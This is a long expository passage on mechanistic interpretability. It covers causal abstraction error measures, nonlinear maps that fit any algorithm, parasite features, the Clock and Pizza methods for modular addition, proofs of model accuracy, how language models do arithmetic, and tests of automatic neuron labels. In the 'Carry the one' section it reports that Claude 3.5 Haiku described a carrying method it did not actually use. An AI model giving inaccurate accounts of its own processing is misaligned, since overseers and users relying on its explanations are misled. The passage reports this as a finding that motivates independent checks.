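Other ways of combining the errors give quite different figures. For the unit with threshold 0.85, if the distance is 1 when unit and rule disagree about firing and 0 when they agree, the worst-case error is 1, the maximum. Beckers and colleagues also define a version that averages over inputs but keeps the worst intervention. This error is 0.5, because setting the partial sum to 0.5 gives the wrong result on the half of the inputs where $c$ is present. Another version starts from the high-level instruction "set the count to 1", which corresponds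 to a partial sum of either 0.5 or 0.6. If both are equally likely, the error is 0.25. Interchange intervention accuracy averages over all pairs, which gives an error of 0.125.

If every input and every intervention has some chance of occurring, these four measures are all zero for an exact description and all nonzero for any other. They differ only in how much error they assign to inexact descriptions. A description with a reported accuracy of 87.5% could therefore still fail half the time under one of the interventions.

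The test also depends on which interventions one allows. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could produce that average, but nobody setting the temperature intends this, and a theory of room temperature is no worse for getting that case wrong. For networks, the usual restriction is to insert only states that some real input produces.

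Whether a description is exact also depends on which inputs are allowed. With a threshold of 0.75, the rule passed every test when each concept was either present or absent, but it can fail when concepts are present to a degree. On the input (1, 0.4, 0), the unit receives 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and fires. Rounding each input to 0 or 1 leaves only $a$ present, so the rule predicts that the unit will not fire. The rule is therefore exact for the eight all-or-nothing inputs and the swaps among them, but only approximate for graded inputs. A claim of exactness is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs and interventions it covers. Smolensky's argument concerns graded patterns of activity, so a test on all-or-nothing inputs cannot refute it.

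*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a method that sorts a network's inputs by whether swaps between them agree with a description, to find a region where the description holds. In the unit with threshold 0.85, leaving out the two inputs that have $b$ without $a$ makes all 36 remaining swaps agree. But a description can also become exact because the task is easier within the selected region. In a logic task from that paper, most inputs in the good region made one part of the formula false. On those inputs, the final answer depended only on the variable $o_3$, so a feature that tracked only $o_3$ could be mistaken for one that tracked the final answer.

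Nobody can test a real language model on every input. If 1,000 randomly chosen swaps all match the description's predictions, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but not that it is zero. Showing that it is zero requires a proof covering all inputs, which is practical only for small networks.

Some approximate descriptions combine an idealisation with an exact abstraction. The ideal gas law, for example, idealises the particles as colliding without friction, then describes the idealised gas by its temperature. Beckers and colleagues show that such a combination always yields an approximate abstraction, though combining the two may change the size of the error. They also find that not every approximate abstraction can be split into these two parts. The 90% success rate reported by McCoy and colleagues therefore doesn't by itself imply that the model is an imperfect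 copy of some clean symbolic system.

### When every algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if one allows any invertible function from the activations of a layer to an equally long list of new coordinates. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an exact abstraction of any network, for swaps between real inputs, on five assumptions:

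1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units at each stage to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Most of these are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that untrained transformers almost surely represent different inputs differently, if one ignores rounding. They concede that some networks have outputs that no activation can produce, but language models seem able to produce all of theirs in practice.

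Such a result is possible because every input produces a distinct activation. A flexible enough map can therefore identify the input from its activation and encode whatever the algorithm computes from that input in the coordinates to be swapped. After the swap, the inverse map turns the mixed coordinates back into an activation. The map can be chosen so that this activation leads the rest of the network to the required answer, since such an activation is assumed to exist. In that case the map, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm.

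Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments with linear maps and with small neural networks as nonlinear maps. In one task, a network receives four short lists of numbers and must determine whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether these answers agree. With linear maps, a description in which the two comparisons are computed separately fitted the early layers of a trained network better than the third, which would suggest where the network makes the comparisons. With nonlinear maps, the description fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated a location. The most complex map got over 80% of swaps right on a network whose weights were still random.

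The next experiments used Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm first decides whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA and then picks the name. Models with 31 and 70 million weights never learn this task, and the model with 410 million starts to learn it only after about 3,000 training steps. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm scored perfectly on swaps for untrained models of every size, even though these models can't do the task. The theorem therefore doesn't cover them, and in that respect the result is more worrying than the proof.

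Smolensky's claim is interesting only if the map between the network and the concepts has to be simple enough that the computation happens in the network and not in the map. Without that limit, the theorem would refute the claim, because any network that solved an intuitive task would have an exact description in whatever concepts one chose. But nobody could read the map in that description, because it would contain all the complexity of the network.

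It is hard to decide how simple the maps should be, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps miss whatever a network stores nonlinearly, but if researchers allow arbitrary maps, every algorithm fits. Research on probes ran into the same conflict between accuracy and complexity years earlier and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled it.

The best reply comes from their own results. The theorem only shows that a perfect map exists, and finding it may require complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, which they compare to extreme overfitting. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with different names. It had evidently learned about particular names rather than the order of names in general. The maps still worked on new test data when the names were familiar, so a routine train-test split would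 not have caught the problem.

Another reply is that simple maps gave more plausible results. As the largest Pythia model trained, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability, while the most complex map scored near 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards linear representations, but that they cannot formally justify the preference. However, even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

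### Several explanations with full marks

Even with a fixed and simple map, more than one explanation can pass the test. The three-input unit with threshold 0.75 agrees with the rule "count $a$ and $b$, then add $c$" on all 64 swaps. It also agrees with the rule "count $b$ and $c$, then add $a$" on all 64 if one swaps $0.5b + 0.3c$ instead. The unit adds all three inputs at once, so it follows neither order of steps.

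Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how often this happens. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test possible explanations exhaustively.

They first searched for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is deleted, and found 85. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the units' activations. They then started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that might implement them. Both algorithms could be mapped onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 different ways altogether.

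The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect fits for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Every network had more than one reading. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced these numbers, up to about four functions, presumably because it left fewer units for each function.

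Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same aim and use the same method of simplification, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This is a little too strict, because a network with spare units may compute XOR twice, in which case both locations are real. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so different gates can easily agree by accident. But neither point resolves the conflict between two different algorithms that fit the same network perfectly. If one computes an OR on the way to the answer and the other does not, they describe different processes, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

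If the aim is to predict or control the network, any explanation that passes the test will do. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different underlying entities but make the same predictions. But a test that thousands of competing explanations can pass is too weak to establish faithfulness. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one. They suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

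### What could restrict the map?

Allowing only linear maps, or only rotations, resolves the dilemma only in part. It excludes many false descriptions, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that it still allows others.

The problem already arises in the toy model from the beginning of this article, whose state is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B, and whose output is the sum of the last two numbers. Take the linear map

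$$z_1 = h_1, \qquad z_2 = h_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}h_1, \qquad z_3 = h_3$$

and swap only $z_1$. Putting A's value, 2, into a run on B gives $h_2 = z_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}z_1 = 1$, so the output changes from 0 to 1. Putting B's value into a run on A gives $h_2 = -1$, and the output changes from 1 to 0. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing. All four swaps therefore support the claim that the first number decides the answer, which is false. The map has tied a number that separates the inputs to a number that moves the output, and the network itself never connects the two.

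Sutter and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce one if a layer has one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and if the inputs cluster tightly enough relative to the distance the swap must cover. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

They then produced parasites in real models. In one test they looked for a rule found in no known language, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Swapping the supposed gender feature in a Pythia model, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, strongly shifted the model's preference between "is" and "are". No researcher would propose that rule, so this case is harmless in itself.

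Their other case is more serious because researchers had thought the explanation plausible. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one from the units to the tens. If a model has a carry feature, inserting "no carry" from another sum should change its answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, rotations had not found such a feature, but the slightly more flexible maps did, and it passed the swap tests well. However, when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two directions involved, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the feature is a parasite, able to control the answer but hardly used. It is not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

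Another check is to compare directions within the network. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects could be aligned with the one that controlled the verb. In the two parasitic cases, the corresponding directions were at right angles within the plane that the map had found. However, Sutter and colleagues do not formally define when two directions in a network are independent, so calling a feature parasitic still takes some judgement. Earlier critics had argued that a swap is misleading if it relies on directions the network ignores, and defenders had replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along such directions.

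Other recent proposals limit the map in different ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never make a vector longer. The paper uses this limit to compare networks, but it would also make parasites harder to produce, because the construction for linear maps works partly by amplifying small differences. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* proposes counting the length of the whole explanation against it, including the description of how the network's parts connect to concepts. Using an eight-layer network as the map would then add a large penalty. But the paper acknowledges that the length of this description depends on who is doing the interpreting, so it gives no neutral way to weigh a simpler map against a more accurate one.

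At a minimum, a test should cover the map as well as the explanation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) does this by evaluating a candidate explanation together with its maps for states and interventions. The experiments above also suggest some practical controls. A researcher can run the same search on an untrained network and on a nonsensical rule, and distrust the method if either scores well. The map should also work on names, words or numbers that were not in its training data, and deleting the feature should impair the behaviour it supposedly explains.

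One can also restrict the hypotheses instead of the map. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* responds to the dilemma by proposing that researchers test only variables with independent support from linguistics, such as the features in a rule of vowel harmony. This would have excluded the rule about feminine subjects and plural verbs, but not the carry, which arithmetic textbooks support.

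## Do networks that calculate follow rules?

Arithmetic is a favourable case for describing a network exactly in terms of concepts. Its rules are familiar and have no exceptions, and some tasks are small enough for researchers to run a network on every possible input. Smolensky illustrated his view with a network that answered questions about an electric circuit and strictly obeyed the laws of physics only under ideal conditions. With arithmetic, researchers can check whether a network that gives exact answers gets them by following exact rules.

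### Adding on a clock

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $n$. Clock arithmetic uses $n = 12$, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add with $n = 113$, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised the answers for these pairs. After about 10,000 passes through them, it also got nearly all the other pairs right, so it had learned something more general than a list of answers.

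They found that the network places numbers on circles and adds angles. For a whole number $k$, the frequency, let $w = 2\pi k/n$. The network represents $a$ by $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$, does the same for $b$, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

It then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is right.

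For 10 + 3 on a clock with $k = 1$, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 sits at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 sits at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the point at 30°, or 1 o'clock. The answer 1 scores 1, but the answer 2 scores 0.87, so a little noise could reverse their order. Repeating the calculation at another frequency and adding the scores widens the gap. With $k = 5$, each hour is 150 degrees and the answer 2 scores −0.87. Over both frequencies, the answer 1 has a total score of 2, and no other answer totals more than 1.

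The network of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies, and removing them reduced it to guessing. The network matched the formulas closely but not exactly. For example, the cosine identity gives its two products equal weight, but at one frequency the network gave them weights of 60.5 and 65.5. The formula for the scores accounted for 95% of their variance. The remaining 5% seems to be noise rather than a missing part of the method, because the network's predictions improved slightly when the researchers replaced its scores with the formula's.

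So a network can give exact answers without exact processing, because it outputs the candidate with the highest score, and small errors in the scores do not change which candidate scores highest.

### Two methods with the same answers

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that the angle-adding method, which they call Clock, is not the only one that networks learn. They trained networks with $n = 59$ and, in one design, fixed the attention weights so that the network could not use attention to do the multiplication that Clock requires.

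This network averaged the two points instead. On a 12-hour clock, the average of the points for 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°, half the angle of the right answer. The average for 7 and 6 lies at 195°, on the same line through the centre, and 7 + 6 is also 1 o'clock. Each line therefore identifies an answer. Zhong and colleagues call this method Pizza, because the answers correspond to slices of the disc. Its scores are

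$$\left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The new factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. It is 0.97 for 7 + 6 and 0.26 for 10 + 3. For 10 + 4 it is zero, because these hours are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. With $n = 59$ no two numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite get weak scores. Several circles with different spacings make up for this. The network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers kept one circle and 91.4% when they kept three.

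For each of these circles, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the scores. The Clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still accounted for 75%. A wrong formula can fit quite well if it shares some structure with the right one, so a good fit is weak evidence unless researchers have also tried rival formulas.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows down the answer. A unit responds to a group of answers that lie close together when counting in steps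 of a certain size, and the right answer is the one that fits every frequency. A prime number such as 113 has no divisors that would give exact remainders, so the groups have no sharp boundaries.

A network needs only a few frequencies to pick out the right answer. By McCracken and colleagues' formula, if $n = 113$ and the network adds up perfectly regular waves at six random frequencies, the right answer leads every other answer by more than 0.6 with 95% probability. For $n = 1{,}130$, eight frequencies give at least as large a lead. When the researchers replaced the units of trained networks with idealised waves, networks without attention kept 100% accuracy on test sums, but transformers needed a second type of wave after the first layer.

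*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly proposes that the different networks compute the same geometric map through different intermediate steps. Both proposals cover more networks because they omit details. For example, "each frequency narrows down the answer" is true of both Clock and Pizza networks, but it does not predict that only Pizza networks will have trouble with opposite numbers. McCracken and colleagues also admit they cannot explain why an extra layer reduces the number of frequencies from about $n/2$ to a handful, or how many units each frequency needs.

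Whether a network has a readable description can also depend on the concepts used to describe it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks use only a few frequencies for modular multiplication if the numbers are ordered as powers of a suitable number, and that they multiply by adding exponents. With $n = 7$, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which leaves remainder 5, as does 2 × 6 = 12. Researchers had thought the method was much less interpretable because all frequencies seemed to be involved, but according to the paper this was only because they had measured waves along the ordinary order of the numbers. A failure to find a simple description in one set of concepts is thus poor evidence that none exists.

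### From an explanation to a proof

An explanation of a network should help show that the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made this idea precise by turning explanations into mathematical proofs of accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention step and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

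The explanation is that the model attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. If the input contains one 40 and three 38s, the 40 gets about 80% of the attention. With three 39s instead, it gets just over half.

Running the model on every input proves its accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof uses the explanation to cover many inputs at once. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that if such a model is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on all sequences that combine these simple ones, so they had to check only the simple sequences. In a proof of this kind, one must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so the guaranteed accuracy may be lower than the real accuracy.

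| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The model's separate paths and the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also that attention grows with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also rough approximations of the attention scores and of the path that bypasses attention | 2 million | 28.3% |

The operation counts are rounded to powers of two. At this size the last proof saves almost no computation, but its operation count would grow more slowly as models get larger.

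The bound also depends on how faithful the explanation is. Some proofs treat the attention scores as if they depended only on the size of the attended number. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was generally higher for models where this approximation was more accurate, although the correlation was moderate at best.

Much of the lost accuracy comes from what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, small deviations from the explanation that follow no pattern that anyone has found. If a calculation adds up 100 errors of size 0.01 with random signs, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. Someone who knows nothing about the signs must allow for a total of 1. In the real models, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and simplifying each matrix causes only a small error. But the worst possible combination of these errors is orders of magnitude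 larger than the actual one, so the resulting guarantee is worthless. Multiplying the full matrices would rule out the worst case, but the explanation was supposed to make that unnecessary.

This is a problem for approximate explanations in general. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" describes all 151 models well, but it doesn't imply that they are 99.92% accurate, because it doesn't explain why its own errors stay small. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation of this exists, and that errors could build up over the layers of a larger network. They suggest reasoning about typical errors instead of the worst ones, which would give up certainty. A weak guarantee shows that the model's reliability depends partly on details the explanation omits, not that the explanation is false.

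Several later projects have extended this work. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how the MLP of a Pizza network converts the half angle into the full one. They found that its units act like the thin strips used to approximate the area under a curve. They aimed to bound the MLP's behaviour by reading each weight about once, without running every input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automatic solvers to check whether a short symbolic explanation matches part of a network throughout a stated domain. If it does not, the solver can return a counterexample.

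*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead seeks guarantees for small neighbourhoods around single inputs, including in GPT-2. Its method succeeds end to end in 40% of cases for the full vocabulary, and in 90% when it considers only 20 candidate tokens directly. The paper attributes most of the difference to a conservative worst-case bound. The method does not cover replacing one word with another, the change most users would care about. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both proofs about whole models and circuits with provable guarantees were still limited to small models as of August 2026.

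### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They used problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number is a single token. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. MLP units at that position build the answer, starting around the middle of the model.

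They found that about 200 units in each of these layers were enough, and that many respond to simple patterns. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. No single pattern determines the answer, but 158 fits more of them than the other candidate answers do. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", something between an algorithm and a memorised table.

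They report a faithfulness of 0.96 for the parts of the model they identified. They measured this by replacing the activity of everything else with its average and checking how much of the right answer's score remained. This shows that they found the right parts, but not that their descriptions of individual units are correct. They classified 91% of the most important units, but an overlap of just over 60% between a unit's strongest inputs and the pattern was enough to count as a match. The labels do have some predictive value, because switching off all the units of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums that fitted the pattern, and by less on other sums.

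They are less helpful for explaining the model's mistakes. On average, sums the model got wrong had more matching units than sums it got right, and the units' total support for the correct answer was only slightly lower when the model was wrong.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in similar models. They fitted the activation for a number $a$ with a straight line and four circles:

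$$\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right], \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

A line and a circle together make a helix, like the thread of a screw. In 36 + 59, the circle with $T = 10$ puts 36 at 216° and 59 at 324°. Their sum is 540°, the same direction as 180°, which stands for a last digit of 5. The circle with $T = 100$ puts the sum at 342°, which stands for 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that circle, so noise could easily turn 95 into 94, but they are 36° apart on the $T = 10$ circle.

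To test the fit, the researchers gave GPT-J one sum and inserted the fitted helix for a number from a second sum. This raised the score of the second sum's answer by 7.2 points, while inserting the real activation raised it by 8.3 points. They also found that about 1% of the model's units could complete 80% of the sums when all other units were held at their averages. Replacing the inputs of these units with fitted waves kept roughly three quarters of that performance.

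Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm. But they could not find the step at which the models combine the two helices into one for the sum, which would distinguish Clock from Pizza or some other method. The evidence was also weakest for Llama 3.1 8B, the best of their three models at addition.

The heuristics and the helix are more compatible than the titles of the two papers suggest. A unit that reads the $T = 10$ circle and is active only above a threshold responds to sums with certain last digits. One that reads the line or the $T = 100$ circle responds to a range of sums. Anyone who looked at these units one at a time would call them heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves play a part, but think that many other features do too.

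The disagreement is about whether an algorithm organises the units. "Clock" implies a definite way of combining angles, whereas "bag" implies that the units contribute independently. The experiments so far don't settle this. Switching off units that support an answer would hurt performance in both cases, and a helix for the sum could result from either many small contributions or trigonometric identities.

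The accounts also cover different behaviour. The heuristics apply to all four arithmetic operations on numbers up to about 1,000, while the helix works best for adding numbers below 100. On three of five other tasks, including integer division, the helix did worse than a general statistical summary of the activations. Both papers describe models that read a whole number as one token, so neither account necessarily applies to models that read one digit at a time.

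### "Carry the one"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which show how labelled features influence one another. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel pathways. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these are enough to give the answer. For example, 95 is the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5. The two pathways resemble the helix, which has a coarse circle for size and a fine one for the last digit.

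When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the one, then add the tens. This explanation is plausible and the method gives the right answer, but according to the graph the model did not use it. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add by being trained to predict the answers. Nothing in that training requires the explanation to match the calculation. This is a single case, and the graph is itself an approximate explanation, but the case shows why a model's account of its own processing needs an independent check.

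Other evidence also suggests that some models don't depend much on carrying. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues' carry feature passed the swap tests, but deleting it barely affected addition. The helix account would explain this, since the $T = 100$ circle gives the tens digit without a separate carry.

Carrying may still be a good description of other networks. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) studies transformers that produce a sum one digit at a time, and analyses their computation as a chain of subtasks such as making a carry and using it. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that activations in language models group by the digit the model is about to write, and that each group splits by the carry coming into that column.

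The school method could also truly describe what the model does when it writes the columns out, because each written carry then becomes part of the input for the next step. Changing a written carry while keeping the digits the same would test this. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes such an experiment with four-digit sums.

### Long sums and borderline cases

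Long sums show more clearly how far a model is from following the rule, because the rule works equally well for numbers of any length. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested frontier models and found that all of them did badly on long additions. Two kinds of mistake made up 88% of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 63% for GPT-5 and 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. Either the model shifted one number relative to the other, or it carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when one added up to 10.

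A rule has no close carries, because 10 is as clearly over the limit as 18. The mistakes cluster at the limit, as one would expect if the model estimates a graded quantity and compares it with a threshold. They also occurred largely independently of one another, so a model that gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$ solves a sum with $m$ of them with probability about $(1-p)^m$, or 82% for $p = 1\%$ and $m = 20$. "The model adds column by column" would then be a fairly good description that fails in a predictable way. Shifted numbers need a different explanation, and the paper suggests that they may be partly due to how models divide long numbers into tokens.

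Language models can do much better than this if someone builds the rule into them. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote weights for addition directly into small Qwen models. The added parts find the digits that belong in the same column and combine them. The resulting models made no mistakes on sums of up to 30 digits, with 100 test problems for each length, although the agent had only been able to try sums of up to 12 digits.

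Even these models don't always follow the rule. A carry can travel through any number of columns that add up to 9, but according to the reports on all ten successful attempts, the model can handle only a limited run of them. Failures start at 5 to 8 such columns in a row, depending on the attempt. If the test digits were random, a column would add up to 9 one time in ten, and the 3,000 test problems would probably contain no run of five. A model can therefore get a perfect score on random tests and still fail on long runs. This exception is known because the agent had written the mechanism and could describe its limits.

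### Training networks to be easier to describe

Nobody can hand-code most of a language model's abilities, but it may be possible to train models so that their workings are easier to read. A full description of a unit with 2,000 nonzero input weights has 2,000 parts, but if a unit has only five, someone can examine each one.

Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero. They then looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do each of a set of simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Deleting a circuit and leaving everything else intact severely damaged performance on its task, so the model depended on it.

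*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models have a meaning, far more than in ordinary models. But the same weight can belong to several circuits and contribute differently to each, so a description of it based on one task may not hold for another.

Training can therefore make a network's processing easier to describe. It does not remove the trade-off between brevity and accuracy that Gross and colleagues found in their proofs. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked, but only by including more connections.

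Sparse models are also less capable for their size. Gao and colleagues report that larger models improve the balance between capability and readability, but that keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Current frontier models are far larger.

We can also learn little from a readable model about the ordinary models people use, unless the two work in the same way. Gao and colleagues therefore trained some sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary model. The training rewards bridges that let the two models exchange layers and still predict text well. Good predictions after an exchange are evidence that the activations carry similar information, but they do not yet show that both models process that information by the same steps.

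## How well do short labels describe what a neuron or feature does?

Researchers can study a small circuit by hand, but a sparse autoencoder for a large language model often has hundreds of thousands or millions of features, so they have language models write the labels. Each label has to describe in a few words what a neuron or feature does in every possible text, and its accuracy depends on how it was written and tested.

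### How automatic labelling works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 read the passages on which the neuron was most active, along with its activations, and wrote a label. It then used the label to guess how active the neuron would be on each token. The label's score is the correlation between these guesses and the real activations, where 1 is perfect agreement. Only about 0.6% of the neurons got a label that scored 0.8 or more.

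The test used ten passages for each neuron, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. A label can score well on these passages and still be a poor description. Suppose a feature is strongly active on names of fruit and weakly active on other words related to food shopping, and GPT-4 labels it "names of fruit". Its activations are 10, 9, 9, 8 and 8 on the five strongest passages and 0 on the random ones. Predicting 10 for each passage about fruit and 0 for the rest gives a correlation of 0.99, even though the label omits the other food-shopping words.

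In 10,000 ordinary passages, however, the feature might be active at strength 9 on 20 passages that mention fruit and at strength 2 on 80 that mention bread or supermarkets. The label then covers only a fifth of the passages that activate the feature. A random sample of five passages would include one of those 80 only about 4% of the time, and even then the correlation would be 0.98. The weak activations add up to 160 and the strong ones to 180, so nearly half of what the feature contributes to the model comes from passages outside its label.

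A label can also cover too much. Huang, Geiger and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001" (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023). The label is wrong for one of the two years it covers. But if one passage in a thousand contains "2001", five random passages will expose the mistake only 0.5% of the time.

Later scoring methods need less compute, including five introduced in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). In a common kind of test, a judge model is given a label and a passage and predicts whether the feature is active there. The research group EleutherAI warns that such scores still mainly measure whether a label covers the activating passages, and that random passages are a weak test of whether it covers too much. For a feature that responds to names of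 fruit, the label "food" would score nearly as well as "names of fruit", because most random passages mention neither.

### Testing the best labels of 2023

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether these fitted the label. Precision is the share of fitting words that activated the neuron, and recall is the share of activating words that fitted the label.

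On average, the neurons were inactive on about a third of the words their labels covered (precision 0.64), and half of the words that activated them fell outside the label (recall 0.50). One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels still did far better than labels paired with random neurons, which scored zero.

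This test is stricter than the claim Bills and colleagues made for their labels. They said that a score above 0.8 meant the label accounted for most of the neuron's *strongest* activity, whereas Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. But the original scores were also almost uncorrelated with the new measure in this sample (−0.1), perhaps partly because they all lay between 0.8 and 1.

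In a second test, Huang and colleagues checked whether the model uses the labelled neurons for the concept in their label. For example, the model continues "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also" with "played", a choice that depends on the verb and the tense. The researchers replaced the values of some neurons with the values those neurons had on another input, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They chose the neurons by their label scores for the relevant concept, by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words, or at random.

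Neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones, except for labels about numbers. Neurons chosen by activation did much better on every task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the relevant words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. So the layer contains neurons that matter for the concept, but the labels failed to identify them. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. This suggests that single neurons are the wrong thing to label, a problem that better-worded labels would not fix. Huang and colleagues cite Smolensky's 1988 paper as one reason to expect important structure to be spread over many neurons.

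Some labels are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of those by Bills and colleagues contain the words "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items" could refer to Italian food, pizza ingredients or both, and it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their test and suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

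### Labels based on effects

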